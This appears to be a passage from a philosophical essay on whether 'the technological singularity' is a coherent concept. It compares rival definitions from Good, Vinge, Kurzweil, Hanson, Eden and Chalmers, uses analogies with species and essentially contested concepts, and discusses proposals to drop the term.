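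The table's test for runaway feedback comes from the speeds that Davidson and Houlden considered. METR's estimate amounts to about two years of progress in one year, which is too slow to pass. It might pass the looser test that Chan and colleagues use, which requires years of advances in months or less, if two years of progress in twelve months is enough.

### Disagreement over facts and over the word

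Clark and Jackson, the analyst who wanted AI that sets its own goals, could accept every figure above and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. If each replaced "singularity" with a description of what he means by it, the descriptions would be compatible. So their disagreement is about the word, unless one disputes the other's facts.

Naam and thezvi disagree about how soon AI will be able to improve itself without much human help. thezvi notes that a simple extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts full self-improvement less than a year away, and sees no clear bottleneck, but allows that one may appear. Naam argues that AI is much less capable in real research than the popular charts imply, and that the gap is widening. Their disagreement is factual, so it would remain even if neither used the word "singularity", and the next year or two of research at AI companies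 should largely settle it.

Part of Naam's evidence depends on what "task length" means. By his calculation, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. But METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would shrink the gap to a factor of three or four. The remaining gap is a disagreement about facts, and it probably exists because real work is messier than a test with clear answers.

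People also disagree about why progress at Anthropic sped up. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. The cause matters to anyone who defines the singularity as an intelligence explosion, because a speed-up from higher spending is not feedback from smarter machines. For anyone who defines it as accelerating change, progress has become faster whichever explanation is right.

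## Whether many definitions make an idea incoherent

Some people conclude from all this disagreement that there is no real idea behind the word. Eden stated the doubt most directly in 2016, when he wrote that the lack of consensus on basic questions "casts doubt whether the notion of singularity is at all coherent". He had in mind questions like these:

- What would cause a singularity, and what would follow from it?
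- When would it happen?
- Would the superintelligent beings be machines or "posthumans", people whom technology had transformed?
- Is the singularity an event or a period?
- Is it unique, or have there been others?

Eden, Moor and colleagues had already published the sentence, almost word for word, in 2012, in the overview that opens *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of essays by supporters and critics. It came out of the difficulty of judging the critics' objections. Eden recalls that he and his collaborators had made little progress by 2009 because they couldn't tell which arguments the critics were attacking. They held conference sessions in Barcelona and Munich, then sent possible contributors 15 questions, beginning with what exactly the hypothesis claims. They wanted to turn the hypothesis into "a coherent and falsifiable conjecture", so they evidently thought this was possible.

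Eden never concluded that the idea was incoherent. Both works go on to offer a definition, and his report calls the term "ambiguous". One of the report's headings uses the word "incoherent" about some versions of the singularity. But the passage below it discusses only critics who find the idea religious or who think the coming change would be nothing special on a cosmic scale, and he does not identify a version that contradicts itself.

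### The argument step by step

Turning the doubt into a conclusion takes an argument like this one:

1. "The singularity" has many definitions.
2. Those definitions are incompatible.
3. A term with incompatible definitions expresses no coherent concept.
4. So claims about the singularity have no determinate content, meaning that nothing settles what would make them true or false.

Words often have many meanings, and "singularity" does even after one removes the entries on Danaylov's list that don't define it. Danaylov begins with five non-technological meanings from Wiktionary, including "a point where all parallel lines meet", and this variety of meanings doesn't make geometry incoherent.

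Eden's list also mixes questions about meaning with questions about fact, so only some of the disagreements on it show that people mean different things by "singularity". Scientists argued for decades about whether an asteroid or volcanoes killed the dinosaurs, even though they all meant the same thing by "extinction". People who define the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence can likewise disagree about its cause and date. Whether it is an event or a period is partly a matter of scale. The Industrial Revolution looks like a single event on a chart of two million years, but it lasted for generations. Whether the singularity is unique does depend on the definition. The shift to farming was an earlier singularity under Hanson's definition, but it was not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

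The premise that the definitions are incompatible can be read in two ways. It could mean that the things they describe could not all exist in one world. Definitions can differ without conflicting in this way, because they may describe different things. "Banks lend money" and "banks are made of mud" are both true, because one is about businesses and the other about rivers. Similarly, a single history could contain accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a failure of prediction, although some of the bolder claims about them do conflict.

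The premise could also mean that the definitions can't all be correct accounts of the same concept, which is often true. For instance, if Anissimov is right that the original concept was about superhuman intelligence, Kurzweil's definition is not a correct account of it. But the argument then depends entirely on the next premise, that a term with rival definitions expresses no coherent concept.

### The comparison with "species"

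The concept of species is a well-known counterexample from biology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*, biologists offer more than twenty prominent definitions. In *A hierarchy of species concepts*, the biologist Richard Mayden counted at least 22 in use and described many of them as "notably incompatible". One defines a species as a group of organisms that breed with one another. Others define it by descent, as a single branch of the tree of life, or by the way of life its members share. Bacteria reproduce without mating, so they would have no species under a strict breeding definition but would under one based on descent.

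Biologists still use the word "species" productively, and governments use it in environmental laws. Some biologists and philosophers, called monists, think that one of the definitions must be right, while pluralists think that several are equally correct and suit different purposes. Biologists can count the birds on an island without settling this disagreement.

Another biologist, Jody Hey, thinks that much of the dispute rests on a mistake. *On the failure of modern species concepts* traces it to 1942, when Ernst Mayr named several methods of identifying species and so made them look like rival concepts. Doctors treat a fever and a positive test as signs of influenza, not as two definitions of it, but people have treated signs of the singularity as definitions. If superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity, as Vinge wrote, then failed forecasts may be a sign that it has arrived.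 Nordhaus's figure of 20% annual growth is also a way of detecting an economic singularity, and replacing it with 15% would not change the concept. Separating signs from definitions shortens the list of rival concepts, but more than one remains, because Kurzweil's definition doesn't mention superhuman minds.

The important difference between "species" and "singularity" is that "species" has agreed examples. Everyone accepts that humans are a species and that dogs belong to one, so a definition that excluded either would clearly be wrong. The boundaries are vague because one species usually turns into another gradually, but the clear cases remain clear. Some biologists and philosophers doubt that "species" names a real category in nature. If they are right, dogs will still exist, but biologists will need another way to describe them.

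Nobody can test a definition of the singularity like this, because people disagree about which events count as examples. Hanson can offer the shift to farming, but people who think a singularity requires superintelligence will reject it. Clark can offer 2026, but Jackson, whose definition requires AI that sets its own goals, rejects that.

Imaginary examples help a little to clarify what "singularity" means. Nearly everyone would use the word for a future in which machines redesign themselves within a year and then remake the world in ways that no one had forecast, but hardly anyone would use it for a century in which technology stood still. Many possible futures fall between these two, including most of what people expect to happen.

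A term can be coherent without any examples. No human has landed on Mars, but everyone knows what would count as a landing, because the description is clear and people agree on it. "Species" has examples but no agreed definition. "The singularity" has neither examples nor an agreed definition, and this is a more serious problem than the number of definitions.

### Ambiguity and family resemblance

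Philosophers have several accounts of how one word can apply to different things without being confused. The simplest is ambiguity. Some ambiguous words, such as "bank", have meanings that have little to do with each other in modern English. The meanings of "singularity" are more like those of "newspaper", which can refer to a printed copy or to the company that publishes it, because they share a history and the things they describe may cause one another. This kind of ambiguity is harmless once speakers say which meaning they intend.

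But ambiguity does not explain why people fight over the word "singularity". Bankers don't accuse anglers of diluting the meaning of "bank", but Anissimov complained that the meaning of "singularity" had been diluted. He and his opponents seem to think that there is one concept and that the other side has it wrong.

Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested a looser kind of unity in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He found no single feature common to all games. Some involve winning and losing, some need skill, and some are just amusing, but they have overlapping similarities, like members of a family. Definitions of the singularity overlap in the same way. Hanson's and Kurzweil's both involve much faster change. Kurzweil's also involves a transformation of human life, as does that of Heylighen, who expects a global superorganism. Vinge's and Good's both require superhuman minds. But Hanson's does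 not require them, and Good's does not include economic growth.

Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance is hard to apply to the singularity because he was comparing games, which anyone can look at, and here there are only definitions to compare. Resemblance is also easy to find. Printing brought rapid change and transformed human life, so it resembles several of the things on the list, but family resemblance gives no way to decide whether it was a singularity.

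The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stricter account by the philosopher Richard Boyd, in which a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property is essential, so a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. But if you know that Lizzy is a dog, you can predict with better than chance accuracy that she has four legs. The singularity could be this sort of cluster if superintelligence reliably produced both very fast change and failed forecasts. Whether it would is a factual question, and people cannot yet observe whether these features usually occur together because there has not been a case.

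### Essentially contested concepts

Some disputes over words last for centuries and don't seem to be misunderstandings. In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) tried to explain why people never stop arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. He thought these disputes were genuine, and that good arguments sustained them even though none could end them.

Gallie illustrated the idea with an imaginary championship in a game something like skittles. There are no points or referees, and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction, and each team's supporters call their side "the champions". Gallie argued that this is one contest, rather than separate contests in fast and straight bowling, because all the teams learned the game from the same model, or "exemplar", and each claims to be carrying on its way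 of playing. They disagree about what made the exemplar's play so good.

He gave seven conditions for a concept of this type.

| Gallie's condition | Does "the singularity" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The term credits something with a valued achievement | Mostly no: some people hope for a singularity and others dread one |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, if one ignores the word "achievement": speed, intelligence and unpredictability |
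| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: Kurzweil puts pace first, and Vinge puts superhuman minds first |
| What counts can change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict | Partly: people have adapted the word to the AI progress of 2025 and 2026 |
| Each side knows that others use the term differently, and defends its own use | Partly: Anissimov did, but most of the executives who announced a singularity gave no definition to defend |
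| All sides accept the authority of an original exemplar | No: there is no agreed singularity |
| Competition between the uses helps to sustain or improve on what the exemplar achieved | No: there is no exemplar to improve on |

Mixed feelings about the singularity are not new. IEET quotes the organisers of a singularity summit, who wrote that some people work to hasten it while others think it dangerous or undesirable. The word's adaptability also has both benefits and drawbacks. For Gallie, openness to change lets each generation find new forms of art or democracy. *Against The Singularity* complains that this adaptability creates "something of a moving target" for critics of the singularity.

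The last two conditions matter most, because Gallie added them to separate essentially contested concepts from ones that are "radically confused". Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, centres the theory on the exemplar. For example, the Christian Right and the Christian Left in the United States both claim to be the true heirs of the Bible and Jesus. Evnine writes that they can't settle the argument by taking separate names, because they are fighting over "who gets to keep the family silver".

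Perhaps Vinge's 1993 essay could be the shared exemplar in this case. Danaylov says he favours "the original Vingean definition", and Clark quoted Vinge in support of a rather different test. A wish to inherit Vinge's idea would explain why people keep arguing over the old word when they could easily invent new ones. But Gallie's exemplars are real instances. The model team actually played the game, and the French Revolution, which he mentions as an inspiration for later democratic movements, was a real attempt to overthrow inequality. Vinge only described a singularity, and people who inherit his description still have to agree on what would fit it.

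A concept can fail Gallie's test and still be coherent. "Triangle" fails it, because nobody argues over what a triangle is. But since the singularity also fails it, its supporters can't excuse their disagreements by comparing them to the long argument over democracy.

### Can people refer to an event that hasn't happened?

People with different theories can still be talking about the same thing. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam used this fact to argue that definitions don't determine what many words refer to. Ancient thinkers wrongly took water to be an element, and chemists now know it is H₂O, but both were talking about the same substance, because "water" refers to whatever is the same stuff as the samples in rivers and cups.

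If "the singularity" worked in this way, the argument from many definitions would fail, because the definitions would be rival theories of one thing and some would be mistaken. Evnine points out that Gallie's contested terms have a similar structure, with an exemplar in place of the sample. But "the singularity" is hard to treat this way, because nobody can collect a sample of a future event.

Things can be named by description as well as by pointing. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier worked out where an unseen planet had to be from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Kripke used this as an example because, even before anyone had seen the planet, "Neptune" could refer to whatever planet was causing the irregularities. Descriptions can also pick out things in the future. People can already discuss the first child born in the 22nd century, although they know almost nothing else about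 that child.

So a future singularity could be named in advance if everyone used the same description, but they don't. Suppose that machines surpass people in all intellectual work in 2045, and that the world economy first grows by 20% in a year in 2070. Someone who introduced the word with Good's description would mean the event of 2045, while someone who used Nordhaus's would mean the event of 2070, and neither would be mistaken about the other's event.

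Two other proposals might still give "the singularity" a single reference. The first defines it as whatever the present trend leads to, which is close to Ulam's report that accelerating progress seemed to be "approaching" something. This definition identifies a single thing only if the trend can lead to just one outcome, but it could lead to superintelligence, a collapse or a long plateau. The second relies on Kripke's idea that later speakers inherit a name's reference from earlier ones, so "the singularity" would mean whatever Vinge meant. This could work for people who intend to follow Vinge, but he used the word in more than one sense, and Kurzweil gave his own definition.

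A claim about a named object can also make sense when the object doesn't exist. In 1859 Le Verrier used the same method to predict a planet, which astronomers called Vulcan, inside the orbit of Mercury. They searched for it for decades and didn't find it because it wasn't there. Einstein's theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit without it. The claim that Vulcan existed was false, but it was clear enough for astronomers to know where to point their telescopes. A precise prediction of a singularity could likewise be coherent and turn out to be false.

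### Banning the word

The most practical way to find out whether people disagree about more than a word is to stop them from using it. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being behind it at some point, because the squirrel always faces him. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

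Chalmers offers a method for testing whether a dispute is verbal. The two sides stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about facts; otherwise, it was probably verbal. If the new sentence contains another doubtful word, they stop using that word too.

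Suppose that in December 2026 Maya says the singularity has begun, and Tom replies that it hasn't and never will. They agree to stop using the word. Maya says that AI is resolving famous mathematical problems faster than mathematicians can absorb the proofs. Tom accepts that, but says that productivity is growing at an ordinary rate and that no machine far surpasses the best people at nearly all intellectual work. Maya accepts that too. They agreed all along about what has happened so far, so this part of their dispute was only about the word.

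Tom's "never will" is different because he and Maya still disagree about it without using the forbidden word. When Maya asks what he means, he says every improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, so progress will level off before machines far surpass people. Maya thinks AI researchers will multiply faster than the problems get harder.

Maya and Tom are now arguing about the returns to AI research, which is a question of fact, so they can look for evidence. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar case to Tom's. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his argument, chip capacity kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put vastly more money and labour into research as its productivity fell eighteen-fold. Maya can reply that each doubling of research effort still yielded roughly five doublings of capacity. Tom can answer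 that AI software may not be like chips.

Chalmers also suggests a shortcut for when people argue over what something is. They can replace the disputed word with numbered versions. Singularity₁ could mean AI advancing science faster than people can follow, and singularity₂ could mean the arrival of superintelligence. Maya thinks singularity₁ has begun and singularity₂ is coming. Tom agrees that singularity₁ has begun, at least for mathematics, but rejects the claim that singularity₂ is coming.

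Chalmers thinks that once people agree on all the other facts, the question of which of the two is *really* the singularity can only be about how a community uses a word. Such questions sometimes matter, for example when a law or contract contains the word, or when the word has strong associations. If Maya and Tom had bet money on "the singularity", they would have to settle its meaning. An executive who tells investors that the singularity has begun may benefit from associations that a plain description of the evidence wouldn't have.

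At least part of the debate is more than verbal, however. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that calling a dispute verbal carries "a heavy burden of proof" when people have argued carefully. Chalmers and Thorstad state their premises mostly without the word "singularity", and they would still disagree if the word were banned.

### How much the argument proves

Banning the word also counters the claim that statements about the singularity have no determinate content. If people can restate such a statement without the word and say what would make it false, the statement had content all along. Good, Nordhaus, and Davidson and colleagues can all do this, so the argument from many definitions fails as a general proof of incoherence.

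A narrower version of the argument succeeds. When a word has several meanings and no agreed examples, and the context doesn't show which meaning the speaker intends, a statement that relies on the word usually has no definite content. Altman's remark that "we are now, like, in the singularity" is a fair example, taken by itself. There are exceptions, such as "No singularity happened in the year 1250", which is true whichever of the main meanings the speaker had in mind.

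Real incoherence is also possible when a single definition combines claims that contradict each other. A definition that included all three of Yudkowsky's strong claims would describe something that could not exist. A carefully written definition can have several parts without this problem. Transpolitica, for example, includes unpredictability among the four elements of its definition, but explains that people can expect profound changes without knowing what new ideas a superintelligence will have.

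Unclear meanings can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Clark and the Collison brothers all announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, but Clark was talking about science, while the Collisons cited a boom in new companies. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement. It is easier to miss than a verbal dispute because nobody has a reason to ask what the others mean.

The same problem would spoil a survey. A forecaster might think there is a 90% chance that AI will greatly speed up AI research by 2030, and a 5% chance that the world economy will grow by 20% in any year before then. She could honestly give either figure as the probability of "the singularity" by 2030. If a hundred people answered with different meanings in mind, the average of their answers would not estimate the probability of any particular event.

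## Proposals to unify the definitions or drop the word

The survey would work if all hundred people answered about the same event. Its organisers could look for a definition that covers what everyone already means by "the singularity", choose one meaning and print it above the question, or leave the word out. Writers on the subject have tried all three approaches.

### Eden's common core

In 2016, after almost a decade of studying the debate, Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity expected by the middle of this century shares three features, a combination he thought was unique to such accounts:

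- Acceleration: some quantity, such as intelligence, computing power per dollar or economic output, grows faster and faster.
- Discontinuity: human history reaches a turning point, which may last a few hours or several decades.
- Superintelligence: minds appear that are so far beyond ours that IQ scores stop meaning anything.

In *The Technological Singularity* (2016), a draft of the definition, Eden calls the conflict among existing accounts "incoherence", so he evidently meant the definition to resolve it.

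An earlier version had only two parts, acceleration and discontinuity. Eden and colleagues counted a manuscript as being about a singularity if it had both when they edited their 2012 essay collection. Eden explains in a footnote to his 2016 report that they had taken superintelligence to be implied.

Their own history of the idea shows that the added feature changed the concept. They name the American writer Henry Adams as probably the first person to describe a technological singularity. Adams proposed in 1904 to measure progress by how much coal society burned, and his later formulas put the singularity at about 2025. Their history also includes the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, who argued in 1970 that output in advanced societies was doubling in less and less time, and who saw the move to a knowledge-based society as one of the two great divides in human history. Coal use and economic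 output can both accelerate without any superhuman mind, so the accounts by Adams and the Tofflers pass the two-part test but fail the three-part one.

The table applies the three-part formula to four well-known accounts and to the physicist Chaisson's account in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, an essay from the 2012 collection.

| Account | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
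|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, as Ulam reported him | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Good | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kurzweil | Yes | In human life, but not in the growth curve | Expected, but not in his definition |
| Hanson | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Chaisson | Yes | No, according to Eden | Yes |

Only Good fits without qualification. Von Neumann's failure is awkward, because Eden calls his remark the canonical definition.

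Kurzweil denies that the growth curve has a break, yet he also calls the singularity a "rupture in the fabric of human history". Both claims can be true if the rupture is in how people live. Eden can then count Kurzweil's singularity as a turning point, but Eden's term "discontinuity" no longer requires any quantity to jump.

Eden also explains discontinuity in two other ways, as a limit on what people can foresee and as the point where IQ scores lose their meaning. But IQ scores could lose their meaning without any sudden change. They rank people against one another, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so only about one of the eight billion people alive today would score above 195. A machine far more capable than that person would have nobody to be ranked against, even if machines had reached that level gradually.

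The earlier singularities Hanson describes, the shifts to farming and industry, were sharp accelerations without superintelligence. Eden's formula doesn't cover them, since it applies only to singularities that people expect by mid-century. But Hanson's definition doesn't require superintelligence for the next singularity either, and Eden lists Hanson among the writers who developed the term. Eden could reply that a careful account would include superintelligence, but then the formula would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about how people use the word.

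Chaisson uses "singularity" for any major milestone in the evolution of the universe, and remarks that the word therefore "oddly, implies plurality". He measures complexity by the energy that flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a human brain uses about 14. Human brains, societies and machines now have comparable values, and Chaisson thinks it entirely reasonable to expect people to merge with machines or give way to them, though the two might simply learn to coexist.

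Eden treats Chaisson as a critic who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. But Chaisson describes the coming change as an "evolutionary leap", and denies only that it will be more important than earlier ones. So "discontinuity" here means special importance, which is yet another sense of the word. Chaisson thinks a singularity is approaching, as he uses the term, even though Eden's formula classifies him as denying that there will be one.

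New usages also do not fit the formula. *Technological Singularity* (Harillo Pla, 2026) reports that academics understand the term as a scenario in which AI becomes uncontrollable. But software can become uncontrollable without being intelligent, as when a computer worm spreads beyond anyone's control.

The formula is more useful as a template for writing definitions. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, adapts the 2012 version by filling in its blanks. In this definition, the accelerating quantity is the intelligence of self-improving AI, which quickly becomes orders of magnitude greater than the average person's. This gives Thorstad a definite claim to argue against. The same template produces Adams's theory if the accelerating quantity is coal.

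### Chalmers's choice of one meaning

Chalmers separated three senses of the word "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. In the moderate sense, it is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He thought the moderate sense was perhaps the core one and used the word only for that, without trying to cover everyone's usage.

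A stipulated definition is useful because it makes claims definite enough to argue with. For example, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount, so that the total gain approached a limit. Chalmers pointed out that his argument had specified a minimum gain, δ, for every generation, which rules out such a series. McDermott could still deny that machines would keep improving by at least δ, but he would then be rejecting a particular premise, which is what Chalmers wanted sceptics to do.

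Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and cultural progress would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That is far less than the gap between a mouse and a person, which was his standard for superintelligence. He could make this calculation only because he had said how large the gap was and roughly how long it would take to cross. He also doubted that cultural progress would be fast enough.

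Chalmers judged his effort "partially successful". He counted seven of the 26 commentaries on his article as wholeheartedly sceptical, and only three of those seven engaged with his arguments in detail.

When one writer stipulated a meaning, others still used different ones, even in the same discussion. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?*, one of the 26 commentaries, defines the singularity as a scenario in which technological advances "virtually explode", and treats self-improving algorithms as just the most popular version. *The Singularity - Overview and Framework* (2012), by the philosopher John Danaher, defines it as roughly the moment when people create superintelligent machines. If people built such a machine themselves and it never designed a successor, the singularity would have happened by Danaher's definition but not by Chalmers's.

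Choosing one sense also leaves out things that people value in the others. Chalmers doesn't count greater-than-human intelligence alone as a full singularity, and he notes that even Vinge's fiction contains less of the feedback process than one might expect. Chalmers's own moderate sense doesn't require what fascinated him when he first met the idea, that all of human history might converge on a single point. He considered this essential at the time, and he admits to being a little disappointed that later discussions have lost it.

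The definition also depends on "intelligence", another disputed word. In a critique for IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define "AI", "AI+" or "AI++" in a talk. Chalmers's article does define them, but only by comparing levels of intelligence, so doubts about ranking minds on a single scale also apply to his definition.

Chalmers's usage has caught on to some extent among academic philosophers. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* treats "technological singularity" and "intelligence explosion" as two names for a period of rapid, recursive self-improvement. Executives and journalists never adopted this narrower meaning, so someone who reads both philosophy journals and newspapers still has to check what the word means in each.

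### A trilemma against the concept

In 2023 the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published an argument for abandoning the concept altogether. Its target is "singularitarianism", the belief that a technological singularity will probably happen soon and that people should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. The argument is a trilemma, a choice among three options that all have unwelcome results:

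1. "Singularity" has its literal meaning. It then refers to something that appears in equations but probably never in nature.
2. The word is a metaphor for drastic change brought about by accelerating technology. The data then fail to support the prediction, because they fit an S-curve as well as an exponential.
3. The word is nonsense. Claims that contain it are then meaningless, and nobody could ever show them to be false.

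The author concludes that there are good grounds for eliminativism, the view that people should stop using the concept.

One of the article's examples of a literal singularity is water going down a drain. A rough formula for the water's speed is c/r, where r is the distance from the centre and c is a constant. If the water moves at 2 centimetres a second 10 centimetres from the centre, it should move at 20 centimetres a second at 1 centimetre and 2 metres a second at 1 millimetre. The formula gives no answer at the centre. No real water moves infinitely fast, as the author says, but whirlpools do exist, so someone who used the formula to predict one would be wrong only about its centre.

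Chalmers similarly says that physical limits would stop an intelligence explosion short of infinity but perhaps far above the human level. The author objects that Chalmers must choose between the literal and metaphorical options. But words commonly change in another way. Physicists borrowed "work" from ordinary English and defined it as force multiplied by the distance moved in the direction of the force. In this sense, someone who holds a heavy suitcase still does no work on it. This differs from the ordinary meaning of "work", but it is neither a metaphor nor nonsense.

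"Singularity" could acquire a technical sense in the same way, and Chalmers's moderate sense is an attempt to give it one. His definition mentions neither infinity nor exponential trends, so calling it literal would not make it a quirk of the equations, and calling it metaphorical would not tie it to those trends. The three options cover every possible meaning only if "literal" or "metaphorical" includes technical senses, and in that case the bad results no longer follow for every meaning.

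The author expects people to defend other senses of "singularity", and compares Hanson to Humpty Dumpty. In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says "glory" to Alice and then tells her that he meant "a nice knock-down argument". The author thinks Hanson does the same when he counts the shifts to farming and industry as singularities. The comparison is partly unfair, because Humpty Dumpty confuses Alice by using his private meaning before he explains it, while Hanson gives a definition that lets readers follow him. But the author is right to ask why Hanson doesn't just write "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", which is slightly longer but doesn't suggest black holes or superintelligence.

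The objection to the metaphorical option concerns evidence rather than meaning. If an S-curve fits the data as well as an exponential does, the exponential forecast lacks support, but it is still meaningful, since people must understand it to check it against the data. The author also suggests that singularitarianism may be false and harmful, and a meaningless belief couldn't be false. The fits to lists of milestones show that the historical data are a weak basis for forecasting a singularity.

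But an S-curve wouldn't rule out superintelligence. The author relies on Modis's view that growth in nature always levels off, and calls it unjustified to expect technology to be an exception. Even if this is right, we still wouldn't know where the ceiling is. Suppose the ability of AI follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 times the human level on some agreed scale. Growth would start to slow when AI reached 500 times the human level, long after it had become superintelligent. If the ceiling were 90% of the human level, AI would never become superintelligent.

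This criticism also leaves out arguments that don't depend on past trends. The article says it is hard to imagine an argument for the singularity as influential as the one from acceleration, although it has already quoted Good's. Good's argument is based on what a machine that designs better machines could do. Chalmers argues from brain emulation and evolution that human-level AI is possible, and he explicitly rejects extrapolation from hardware because he thinks software is the main obstacle.

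The article has one objection that could affect these arguments, the Slowdown Hypothesis, which it takes from the researchers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti. Nobody has a complete list of the processes that make up general intelligence. Each newly discovered process needs its own research and may interact with all the others, so progress could slow as the list grows. This is a reasonable factual doubt about the premise that human-level AI will arrive soon, but it gives no reason to think that Good's words are meaningless.

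Eliminativism follows only if the word is nonsense, and the article never shows that it is. It argues that singularitarians would dislike the consequences of both the literal and metaphorical readings, which leaves them only with nonsense. But a prediction can be false or badly supported and still be meaningful. The article also concedes that machines might reach superhuman intelligence even if all talk of the singularity is nonsense, so banning the word would leave the main question open.

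### Writers and organisations that dropped the word

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 debate with the journalist George Dvorsky on the website io9, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues that the word can be meaningful and still cause more trouble than it is worth. He accepts that people could in principle build machines smarter than themselves, but he objects to calling this a singularity, which for him means dividing by zero. He argues that a machine twice as smart as a person could not suddenly make itself infinitely smart.

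Dvorsky answered that nobody was claiming it could. Naam replied that they should then stop using the word "singularity", because people meant very different things by it, as their own conversation showed. He added that the word had a religious aura, and that people offered the singularity as the answer to illness, climate change and poverty.

Dvorsky had understood the word as an event horizon, a blind spot in people's ability to predict. But he agreed that it was time to retire it, because "it describes what we don't know rather than what we do know". He suggested "Machine Intelligence Explosion" and "Superintelligent Digital Ecologies" instead. They still disagreed about how dangerous self-improving software would be, and they didn't need the word to argue about it. Naam thought that many problems are so hard that exponentially more computing power brings only steady progress, while Dvorsky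 argued that an AI might not need enormous computing power to do great damage.

Bostrom made the same choice in *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014. He wrote that people had used "singularity" confusedly in many senses and that it had acquired techno-utopian and almost millenarian associations. Most of these senses and associations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more precise terms.

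Bostrom's *Superintelligence* keeps some of the mathematics. In one of his models, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving the system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Growth speeds up as the system contributes more of the effort itself, and under his assumptions intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Bostrom notes that these assumptions would fail near the physical limits of computing. The book therefore avoids the word "singularity" but includes a mathematical singularity as an idealisation. Some readers used the word anyway. For example, *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) describes the book's back story as developed through "the singularity".

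The best-known change of name was made for largely practical reasons. The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University, which had bought its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before. It chose the new name after market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They advised choosing a general name because an organisation's work can change.

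*Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, supports the name change because "singularity" has "pretty much lost its meaning". The announcement itself does not give this reason, so the change is weak evidence that AI researchers found the concept confused, though it does suggest that the word had become a burden for an organisation that wanted to recruit them.

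### Whether the substitutes are clearer

"Intelligence explosion" has started to lose its precise meaning in the same way. Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, uses both it and "singularity" for the view that superintelligent technologies will emerge, with no mention of feedback. Ugar's complaint, which would apply whatever term was used, is that such talk is hype that distracts ethicists from present problems such as algorithmic bias.

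Some proposed replacements for the term are clear but refer to something else. Elias finds "technological singularity" imprecise and suggests talking instead about a change from dead technology to living technology, which produces and maintains itself. If every human disappeared tomorrow, today's data centres would rust and factories would stop, but living technology would keep running and improving. This is a fairly definite test, but not for superintelligence, because a network of simple robots might pass it while a brilliant AI that depended on human electricians would fail.

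"AGI" became popular partly because the meaning of "AI" kept changing. Eden noted in 2016 that challenges such as chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* had once seemed nearly impossible for machines, and that experts had started using "AGI" for the point at which machines rival people across a wide range of abilities. This leaves open how wide the range must be and which people machines must rival. For AGI, OpenAI's charter requires that AI outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Hassabis requires the full range of human mental abilities, including many that people aren't paid to use.

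In October 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a measurable standard for general intelligence, under which an AI must match a well-educated adult across ten kinds of mental ability. They scored GPT-5 below 60%, partly because it could not form lasting memories. Four months later the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues argued in *Nature* that current language models already had general intelligence. They argued that it is unreasonable to demand that a machine excel at everything, since no person does. The two groups disagree partly about what the term "general intelligence" should require.

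"Superintelligence" has kept its meaning better. In October 2025, a public statement calling for a ban on its development described it as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition. But the following month Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, announced that the company would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which he expected would tend to specialise in fields such as medicine. A system that surpassed every doctor but could do nothing else would not meet Bostrom's definition.

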